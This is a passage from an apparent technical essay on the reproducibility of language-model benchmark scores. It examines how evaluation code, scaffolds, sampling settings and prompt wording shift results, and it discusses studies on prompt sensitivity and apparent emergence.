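Changes of this kind led to a public argument in 2023. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at recognising prime numbers and at writing code that runs. Many users took this as confirmation that OpenAI had degraded the model.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology. The original test asked 500 questions such as "Is 17077 prime?", and the right answer was always yes, the same flaw as in the Modus Tollens task. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers of similar size. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite, while GPT-3.5 switched the other way. All the versions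 usually answered without working through the divisions.

The effect on the score is easy to calculate. If a model says "prime" with probability $q$ whatever the number, then

$$\text{accuracy on primes} = q, \qquad \text{accuracy on composites} = 1-q, \qquad \text{accuracy on an equal mix} = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

When $q$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, accuracy collapses on a test of only primes but doesn't change on an equal mix of primes and composites.

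The coding result had a similar explanation. The June version put extra text around its code, and the test counted only replies that would run without editing, without checking whether the code was correct. The change in formatting therefore lowered the score, unlike in the game competition, where a formatting change had raised it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a model gets its capabilities from its initial training, which companies never repeat because it costs so much, and that the cheaper fine-tuning that follows mainly affects how it behaves. This argument is less convincing than their test, because fine-tuning could in principle damage a capability too. They showed only that the study gave no evidence of a lost capability, not that GPT-4 had lost none. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou himself called it very difficult to say in general whether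 the models were getting better or worse.

In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability out of the model. An exact re-run on a changed model can therefore score low even if the ability is intact. For someone whose software depends on the old prompt, though, the practical effect is much the same as if the ability were lost.

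OpenAI offers dated model versions that it promises not to alter. Angermeir and colleagues wanted to test this promise but could not, because too few of the papers specified a dated version.

### Three programs for one benchmark

Also in 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, attributed the gap to different evaluation code. Meta had adapted the code written by MMLU's creators at Berkeley, while the leaderboard used the evaluation harness from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, a program that runs many benchmarks. Hugging Face ran both versions, and a third from HELM, on the same models.

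The table gives overall scores for three models and shows how each program handled one item, a question about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation.

| | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening line | "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about us foreign policy." | The same, with an extra space | None |
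| Label before the question | None | "Question:" | "Question:" |
| Label before the options | None | None | "Choices:" |
| What counts as the answer | The most probable of the letters A to D | The letter that the model generates | The most probable full answer, such as "A. It damaged support for the US model of political economy and capitalism" |
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
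| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Write $x$ for the prompt, $V$ for all the tokens the model knows, and $a_i$ for the full text of option $i$, made up of tokens $a_{i,1}, a_{i,2}$ and so on. The three scoring methods choose:

$$\text{Original: } \arg\max_{\ell \in \{A,B,C,D\}} P(\ell \mid x)$$

$$\text{HELM: } \arg\max_{w \in V} P(w \mid x)$$

$$\text{EleutherAI: } \arg\max_{i} \sum_t \log P(a_{i,t} \mid x, a_{i,1}, \dots, a_{i,t-1})$$

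In Hugging Face's example, the model's most probable next word is "Zygote", but the correct answer's letter is more probable than the other three. The original code marks this correct and HELM marks it wrong. The EleutherAI program might do either, because it adds up the probabilities of whole sentences.

The choice of program also affected the ranking. LLaMA 65B beat Falcon 40B by at least 6 points on the first two programs but scored lower on the third. GPT-NeoX scored higher on the EleutherAI program, so that program was not simply stricter.

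The three programs differ in both prompt and scoring method, so this comparison can't fully separate their effects. But LLaMA 65B gets almost identical scores from the original code and HELM, even though their prompts differ slightly. The EleutherAI harness's different score therefore probably comes mainly from scoring whole answers instead of letters. EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their version to match the original, so "MMLU on the EleutherAI harness" refers to two different tests, depending on the date.

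Testers still write their own versions of benchmarks. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research institute Epoch AI, which tests new models itself, compares four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each program uses a different prompt template, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1.

### Answers that vary between identical runs

Even with the same model, prompt and program, the score may change from run to run. One paper in the software-engineering audit used GPT-3.5 to find security flaws in code. Across 30 runs with one of its prompts, accuracy stayed between 50% and 54%, but precision, the share of flagged programs that really had a flaw, ranged from 50% to 82%. Precision probably varied more because it is calculated from only the flagged programs, while accuracy is calculated from all of them. The original researchers had run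 their experiment twice, too few times to reveal a range like this.

Failed requests also cause results to vary. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes Epoch AI's July 2025 test of Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems, in which network errors and timeouts affected eight of the 48 questions. Epoch AI sent those straight to scoring, where an unfinished answer usually counts as wrong, so Grok 4's score of 2% includes eight questions it did not have a proper chance to answer.

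### When a laboratory and an independent tester disagree

There was also a dispute about how well OpenAI's o3 did on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that the model had solved more than 25% of the problems, when most rivals managed about 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

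Chance is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap between OpenAI's figure and Epoch AI's. OpenAI's figure probably came from 180 problems and Epoch AI's from 290, which makes the standard errors about 3 and 2 points. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), more computation per question or a different set of problems. It doesn't list the wording of the prompt as a possible cause.

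BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. That figure probably came from the same questions with less computation, in which case the change of questions may not have mattered much. The model had also changed. The version tested in December used more computing power than the one OpenAI released, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 also did significantly worse than the preview on a different set of reasoning puzzles.

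Nobody else can easily check either score. OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI cannot share them without OpenAI's written permission. Keeping the problems private helps keep the answers out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from re-running the test exactly.

A case from September 2026 is easier to interpret because the independent tester ran both set-ups. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules without instructions. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its new model, gives a score of 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's creator, ARC Prize, reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold and 99.9% with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that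 the model saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, adapted scaffold | Approximate cost, standard | Approximate cost, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
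| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

At maximum effort, changing the scaffold adds 35.9 points, and picking the best effort level adds the other 1.3. Extra computation doesn't explain the gap, because the adapted scaffold cost less to run at every effort level. In a test with many steps, the scaffold determines how much of the model's earlier work is included in the prompt at each move, so changing the scaffold partly means changing the prompt.

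ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which seems right. The standard scaffold is better for comparing models, and the adapted one shows what Astra can do with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI lists Astra's 99.9% next to 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but mentions the adapted scaffold only for Astra in the table's footnote, so the two scores probably come from different set-ups.

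Some of the other scores in the announcement changed after publication. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies and found that the FrontierMath Tier 4 score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day. OpenAI's page now shows 87.8% again. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the current version has 41 private questions, so these scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers. OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few points with the exact model version, scaffold and run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates.

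Other comparisons come closer to changing one thing at a time:

| What changed | Model and test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording and temperature | gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond (Epoch AI) | 74% to 80%, no more than identical runs vary |
| Prompting method | Gemini Ultra on MMLU (Mai and Liang, from Google's figures) | 83.7% to 90.0% |
| Reasoning effort, low to max | Astra on ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold (ARC Prize) | 17.5% to 62.7% |
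| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (Epoch AI) | Up to 15% |
| Software interface to the model | MiniMax's model on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents (Epoch AI, from MiniMax's figures) | 23 points |

### What to publish

Several organisations have tried to standardise these details. *OLMES* (2024) is an open standard for testing base models that specifies the layout of each item, the solved examples, the form of the task and how to adjust answer probabilities for length. NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft of voluntary practices, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (July 2026), hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, also covers automated tests, but leaves problems specific to agents, such as scaffold design, to the NIST draft and other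 guides.

Taken together with the cases above, these standards and the practice of the more careful testers suggest that a paper should publish:

- **The items:** the benchmark's version, which part of it the test used and any questions left out. Epoch AI's June 2026 update corrected errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, so a score without a version number is hard to interpret. If the items have to stay private, a few public examples with full logs are a partial substitute.
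- **The full prompt as sent:** any system message, the instructions, the solved examples in order, and the layout down to spaces and line breaks.
- **The model:** its dated version, the date of the test and the company whose servers ran it. A second set of results from a downloadable model gives later researchers something they can still run.
- **The settings:** temperature and other sampling settings, reasoning effort, token limits, and the treatment of failed requests. Epoch AI raised its FrontierMath token limit tenfold in November 2025 and recorded the change under a new version number.
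- **The scoring method and metric:** whether the program compares probabilities or reads generated text, how it adjusts for length, and how it finds the answer in a reply. If another model does the grading, the paper should name that model's version too.
- **The code:** the exact version of the evaluation program and of every library it needs. Shared programs such as the EleutherAI harness make this easier, provided that the paper gives the commit hash, a code that identifies one version of the software, as Hugging Face did.
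- **The scaffold:** for tests with several steps, the tools available and what the model can remember between steps.
- **The number of runs:** with the score from each, or at least the range.
- **The raw outputs:** every prompt and reply, as Mai and Liang provide for their MMLU tests.
- **Any later corrections:** the old score, the new one and the reason for the change.

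## How far can wording alone move a score, and is the effect fading?

A score that others can reproduce exactly can still come from a single prompt. If other reasonable wordings would have given very different scores, the published one partly reflects the testers' choice of words. In tests from 2023, the best and worst of ten prompt layouts typically differed by 7.5 percentage points, and on a few tasks by more than 70. Some of this early variation came from the way testers read the answers, and models now look fairly steady on tasks they do well. But they still often get a question right in one wording and wrong in another, especially on tasks they can only partly do, which are also where researchers report emergence.

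### Five kinds of meaning-preserving change

A meaning-preserving change alters the text of a prompt but leaves the question and its right answer the same.

| What changes | Example | How it can alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | "Answer:" becomes "ANSWER -" | The text splits into different tokens and resembles different training documents |
| Instruction wording | "a word that excludes the letter e" becomes "a word that lacks the letter e" | The new phrase may be less familiar, or suggest a different form of reply |
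| Order of solved examples | The same five examples in reverse | The model may lean towards the answers it saw last |
| Order or labels of answer options | The right answer moves from A to C | The model may favour a particular letter or position |
| Paraphrase of the question | "What is the capital of France?" becomes "Which city is France's capital?" | Different words call up different associations, and the training data may contain the original wording |

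A model calculates its answer from the whole text of the prompt, so a new separator or synonym changes the calculation, usually slightly. When two answers are almost equally probable, a slight change can reverse which one is more probable. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that a classifier could identify which of ten layouts a prompt had used from LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before it answered. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they examined.

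They also defined the measure that this literature uses most. *Prompt spread* is the gap between a model's best and worst score $S$ over a set $P$ of meaning-preserving prompts:

$$\text{prompt spread} = \max_{p \in P} S(p) - \min_{p \in P} S(p)$$

Spread can only grow as a tester tries more prompts. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 layouts to 20 adds at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Part of any spread is also luck. Suppose that each wording flips some answers at random and that no wording is better overall. With $n$ wordings, $N$ questions and an accuracy of $a$, the expected gap between best and worst is then at most about

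$$d_n \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}, \qquad d_{10} \approx 3.1, \quad d_{200} \approx 5.5$$

At 50% accuracy, the highest and lowest scores from ten wordings tested on 1,000 questions could differ by about 5 points through chance alone. With 200 wordings and 100 questions, the gap could be about 27 points. A spread is therefore hard to interpret without the number of wordings and questions.

### Early tests of layout and instructions

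Sclar and colleagues tested six models, including three sizes of LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They wrote rules to generate layouts an ordinary user might choose, with different separators, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and option labels, and drew ten layouts at random for each task. They kept the task description and solved examples the same, as well as the order of the examples, which Lu and colleagues had shown to matter in 2022. The median spread was 7.5 points, more than the 5 or so that chance alone could produce on test sets of about 1,000 items. For LLaMA-2-13B, the spread reached 76 points on one task.

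Single edits could have large effects:

| Task | Edit | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of stereotype in a passage | A space instead of a colon after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Another task with passages | An extra space after each double colon | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Classifying comments | Lower-case labels instead of capitals | 61.4% | 71.4% |

Sclar and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and most edits did much less. A single edit moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases when they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, and in 24% when they read the generated text. The task in the first row has four possible answers, so blind guessing should score about 25%. The score of 4.3% suggests that the colons pushed the model towards particular wrong labels, rather than just making it lose track of the task.

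The effects were hard to predict. When Sclar and colleagues made two edits in a row, accuracy rose both times or fell both times in about a third of cases, as it would if the three scores came in random order. Layouts that suited one model often didn't suit another. If LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least 2 points under a different one.

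In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) changed the instruction instead. They had GPT-3.5 write about 200 versions of the instruction for each of 25 tasks, and people removed the 10–16% that no longer fitted the task. They then ran up to 16 open models, with 80 million to 15 billion parameters, on 100 items per version. For another 14 tasks, they used 7 to 12 human-written instructions.

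The main question was whether different instructions rank the models in the same order. The study measured this with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every instruction gives the same order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. On ten simple word tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, it was between 0.63 and 0.87. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of instructions put the models in mostly opposite orders. But with about 200 instructions to choose from and only 100 items for each, part of the disagreement in the most extreme pair is due to chance.

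The single-word edits are harder to dismiss. When the instruction asked for a word that "lacks" a letter instead of one that "excludes" it, one version of Google's Flan-T5 rose from 19% to 81%, while a smaller version fell from 54% to 12%. The scores on this task are all multiples of 1/26, so it probably had one item for each letter of the alphabet. Even with so few items, a rise from 5 right answers to 21 is far too large to be luck.

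Some of the edits weren't as neutral as they look. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 8% when asked which word is a rhyme for "{query}", "{word1}" or "{word2}", and 85% when a colon replaced the first comma. With the comma, a reader could take all three words as things to rhyme with, while the colon shows that the last two are the options. Guessing between two options would score 50%, so the 8% suggests that the model was doing something else, such as offering its own rhyme, which the scoring script would mark wrong.

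### Averages move less than answers

A benchmark score can stay still while many of the answers behind it change. If rewording $N$ questions turns $g$ wrong answers right and $l$ right answers wrong, then

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{g-l}{N}, \qquad \text{share of questions affected} = \frac{g+l}{N}$$

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, asked GPT-4o the science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times each. Changing the start of the prompt from "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" moved the success rate on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction, but the differences cancelled out over the whole set. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found the same pattern when they paraphrased factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed only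 modestly, but the share of questions whose answers switched between right and wrong reached more than 23%.

### Measuring accessibility

The same group followed this up in October 2026. In the new study, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, measure how a model does on each question across many wordings. The *accessibility* $A_q$ of question $q$ is the probability that the model answers it correctly in a randomly chosen meaning-preserving wording. With $m$ wordings, the estimate is the share that the model gets right:

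$$\hat{A}_q = \frac{\text{wordings answered correctly}}{m}$$

A question is reliable if the model gets every tested wording right, absent if it gets none right, and brittle if the result depends on the wording. The average of $A_q$ over the benchmark, $\mu$, is the expected score for a randomly chosen question and wording.

Now suppose that a user tries $k$ wordings. The probability that all of them succeed on question $q$ is $A_q^k$, and the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-A_q)^k$. Averaging over questions gives two measures:

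$$\text{Reliable@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\big[A_q^k\big], \qquad \text{Access@}k = \mathbb{E}_q\big[1-(1-A_q)^k\big]$$

Putting $\hat{A}_q$ directly into these formulas would give biased results when there are few wordings, so Faghih and colleagues count sets of wordings instead. If the model gets $c$ of $m$ wordings right, the fraction of sets of $k$ wordings that contain only successes is $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$, and the fraction that contain at least one success is $1-\binom{m-c}{k}/\binom{m}{k}$.

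Two models with the same average score can rank in opposite orders. Suppose Model X answers every question correctly in 60% of wordings, while Model Y answers 60% of the questions correctly in every wording and never answers the rest correctly.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average accessibility | 60% | 60% |
| Access@2 | 84% | 60% |
| Reliable@2 | 36% | 60% |
| Access@5 | 99% | 60% |
| Reliable@5 | 8% | 60% |

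Model X is better for someone who can check the answer and try again, and Model Y is better for a system that nobody supervises. The ranking depends on the use because moving accessibilities towards 0 and 1 while keeping their average fixed raises Reliable@$k$, since $a^k$ curves upwards, but lowers Access@$k$, since $1-(1-a)^k$ curves downwards. A model's *reliability curve* plots the share of questions whose accessibility is at least $\tau$, for every $\tau$ from 0 to 1. Faghih and colleagues prove that if two models have equal averages and their reliability curves cross exactly once, the models always come out in opposite orders (or tie) on the two measures.

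### What the accessibility study found

Faghih and colleagues tested models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-Mini, with 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two other OpenAI models and a separate program for comparing meanings rejected any that changed the question. Human annotators agreed with these checks on about 97–98% of 1,072 pairs. Each benchmark ended up with 106 to 902 questions, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per question. Each column of the table shows the median over models.

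| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Right in every wording | Right in at least one | Outcome depends on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
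| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |

The MMLU figure in the last column means that for 37% of questions, at least one of about seven wordings gave a different outcome from the others. It doesn't mean that rewording the questions would lower a typical model's score by 37 points. Testing more wordings could only raise the figure, whereas two wordings picked at random disagree much less often.

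These results matter for claims that a model cannot do something. Of the GSM8K questions that the median model failed in the original wording, it could answer 64% in at least one other wording and 28% in most wordings. Models can also pass a question in its original wording and fail it in others. On 11.3% of MMLU questions, the original wording gave the opposite result from most of the other wordings.

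Some of this variation could be noise between identical runs. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with four models and the same wordings, 1.2–2.3% of outcomes changed. They therefore ran a controlled comparison with four models and three benchmarks, sampling five answers to each of seven wordings. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed in correctness more often between wordings than between repeats of the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between repeats. In the one exception, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so correctness had little room to vary. This is good evidence that wording itself has an effect, although the comparison didn't cover MMLU, MATH-500 or BFCL.

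Reversals like the one in the example also occur with real models. Among 118 pairs of models whose average accessibility differed by at most 2 points, Access@5 and Reliable@5 gave opposite orders for 53%. That figure overstates the effect, because similar averages make a high figure almost inevitable. For any model, Access@2 and Reliable@2 add up to exactly $2\mu$, so if two models have equal averages, the one with the higher Access@2 must have the lower Reliable@2. The reversal was larger than 2 points and statistically significant on both measures for only eight of the 118 pairs. In the largest of these, on MMLU, LLaMA-3 8B was 10.0 points ahead of LLaMA-3.1 8B on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5.

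### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring, which can make a model look unstable when only the form of its reply has changed. They ran seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and scored most of the results twice, first with conventional methods and then with another language model that judged whether each reply matched the right answer.

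On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% across the templates when the program compared the probabilities of the answer options, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the language model was the judge, the average was 90% and the standard deviation was about half a point. Guessing would score 25%, so some templates probably led Gemma-2 to start its reply with something other than an option label, which would make the labels' probabilities nearly meaningless.

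This shows that scoring alone can produce a huge spread. Scoring also mattered in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, where Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) reworded the answer options and gave each option the score of its best paraphrase. This narrowed the gaps between English and other versions of the same test by 1.5–2.5 points on the ARC benchmarks, so the original gaps partly reflected how the options were phrased.

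But Hua and colleagues' own data don't support the idea that sensitivity is mostly an artefact. They had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates, which removes the problem of rigid scoring. The first two columns below show how closely the model rankings agreed across templates, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, conventional scoring | Ranking agreement, language-model judge | Questions with the same human verdict under all 12 templates |
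|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

Over all six benchmarks, the figure in the last column is 73%. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but it also means that the template changed whether the answer was right on 27% of questions. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the four for these models, the template changed this on almost half of the questions. These figures fit well with the accessibility study. Better scoring makes the *average* much steadier, but individual answers still change.

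Grading answers with a language model instead of a strict program adds a second prompt, the judge's instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five judge models five wordings of the same grading instructions. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Repeating identical instructions gave 0.89. Rewording the instructions for grading factual answers gave an average of 0.47, ranging from 0.20 to 0.85 depending on the judge. However, those judges gave marks from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement than the right-or-wrong verdicts Hua and colleagues used. Hua and colleagues also checked their judge against human graders and a second model, and found close agreement with both.

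When re-running an old claim, it matters which explanation is right, because if the scoring method caused a low score, the model had the ability and the test failed to measure it. But most early emergence claims concern base models, and Hua and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned ones, so their results don't show how much of the variation in those older scores came from the scoring method.

### When rankings change

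Several studies report that rewording lowers scores but hardly affects which models do best. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) made five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions from six benchmarks and tested 34 models on them. Scores fell significantly, while rankings remained fairly stable. Scores may have fallen because the models had seen the original questions in training, or because automatic paraphrases are slightly worse questions. The stable rankings are less surprising, because the models' average scores ranged from 24%, no better than guessing, to 87%, and a change of a few points won't reorder models that far apart.

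Other studies from 2026 found larger changes. Subasic and colleagues had a judge rank four models under five wordings of its instructions. The ranking never changed on one dialogue task, but on factual answers about short passages, models changed position in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts, and a different model often came first. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, with about 40 prompts for each of 11 tasks. In a deliberately extreme comparison, they could put any of the six in first place by giving it its best prompts and the others their worst. When one model got its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, the changes were smaller, such as a rise from fifth place to third.

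These results suggest that a large lead usually survives rewording, but a small one may not. The accessibility study fits this pattern. Average accessibility and ordinary accuracy ranked the models almost identically. But in 40 of the 164 pairs of models within 3 points of each other in accuracy, there were fewer questions that the more accurate model got right in every wording.

### Do better models grow out of it?

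Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (February 2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, make the strongest case that the problem will fade. They argue that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered that task, so researchers may not need to measure robustness separately. They tested nine open models on six datasets, with 100 questions from each. Every question appeared in 24 configurations, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of solved examples, three levels of random noise in the text and two temperatures. Robustness was the share of questions on which a model gave the same answer all 24 times.

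Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, they averaged 95–97% accuracy and gave fully consistent answers on 81–94% of reviews. By comparison, a model with 97% accuracy that made errors independently in each of the 24 configurations would get all 24 right on only $0.97^{24} \approx 48\%$ of reviews. This comparison favors the models, because real errors cluster on the harder reviews, which alone makes answers more consistent. Still, the basic finding seems right, because if a model does a task almost perfectly in many configurations, its answers can't depend much on wording.

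The 92.4% figure is less informative about differences between models. Average accuracy ranged from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB, so much of the relationship probably comes from comparing hard datasets with easy ones. On a single dataset, models with similar accuracy can differ a lot in consistency. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b scored within a point of each other on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, yet one was consistent on 78% of questions and the other on 56%. The study is also a limited test of wording because it used only two paraphrases per dataset. High consistency can also accompany low accuracy. In an older set of results that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reanalysed, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models on a financial reasoning task, with an accuracy of 4%.

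Their own experiments included no closed models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, alongside open models. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest fall in accuracy for each kind of change. The table gives the average fall in percentage points.

| Model | Typos and spacing errors | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrases |
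|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Some of the effect seems to be fading. Stray characters, which are similar to the layout changes that affected scores so much in 2023, hardly affect the two closed models. Typos lower every model's score by a similar amount. Paraphrases do little harm except to GPT-5, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that models may find paraphrases written by a language model easier to process than text written by people. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, and newer models have since overtaken both closed models, so the table may not reflect how the best current models behave.

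Reasoning doesn't always make a model less sensitive to wording. Faghih and colleagues compared six sizes of Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode. On GSM8K, the share of questions whose outcome depended on wording fell from 26% without reasoning to 19% with it. On MMLU, that share rose from 35% to 49%, even though accuracy fell by only 3 points.

Even if robustness always followed mastery, this wouldn't help much with claims of emergence, which concern tasks that models are only beginning to do. The arithmetic of accessibility explains why. If a model answers a question correctly in a share $A$ of wordings, the probability that two random wordings give different outcomes is

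$$2A(1-A)$$

This is zero when $A$ is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 50% when $A$ is one half. Wording therefore matters little when a model always fails, as on most of SimpleQA, and little once it always succeeds. It matters most in between. Romanou and colleagues use the same quantity to split the variance in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the wording:

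$$\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(A)}_{\text{questions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(1-A)]}_{\text{wording}}$$

They find that wording can account for up to half of the total, but they ran each prompt only once, so their figure includes some random variation.

Rewording a prompt can still change a small model's score by a large amount. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), an October study of simple jobs within AI agents, Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.3% on one task and 55.1% after a neutral rewording. Rewording can also affect the apparent gap between large and small models, because it can help one and harm the other. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) describes a change to word forms that improved the large model Command R+ by 23.6% on summarisation tasks but made LLaMA 3 8B 16.4% worse.

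## Can a change of prompt create, remove or move a jump in ability?

A jump in a scaling curve is a gap between small and large models, so a new prompt changes the jump only if it affects some sizes more than others. If the prompt adds 5 points to every model's score, the curve moves up but keeps its shape. If it lowers the small models' scores by 20 points and leaves the large models' scores unchanged, a steady rise can turn into a jump.

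Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, gave three sizes of Llama the same questions in several formats. In one format, the ability to answer them seems to be missing at every size. In another, it appears between 1 and 3 billion parameters. In a third, even the smallest model has it, and scores rise steadily with size.

### A worked example

Imagine a test of four-option questions for models of four sizes. A model knows the answer to a question with probability $a$ and copes with the format with probability $f$. Coping might mean linking the answer it favours to the right letter. If it fails at either part, it guesses. Assuming that the two parts are independent,

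$$\text{score} = af + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-af) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4}af$$

Now let knowledge grow evenly with size and compare three formats.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of knowing the answer, $a$ | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Format that only large models cope with, $f$ | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Score | 26% | 28% | 55% | 69% |
| Format that every model copes with, $f$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
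| Score | 46% | 54% | 61% | 68% |
| Format that is equally awkward for all, $f$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 36% | 40% | 44% | 48% |

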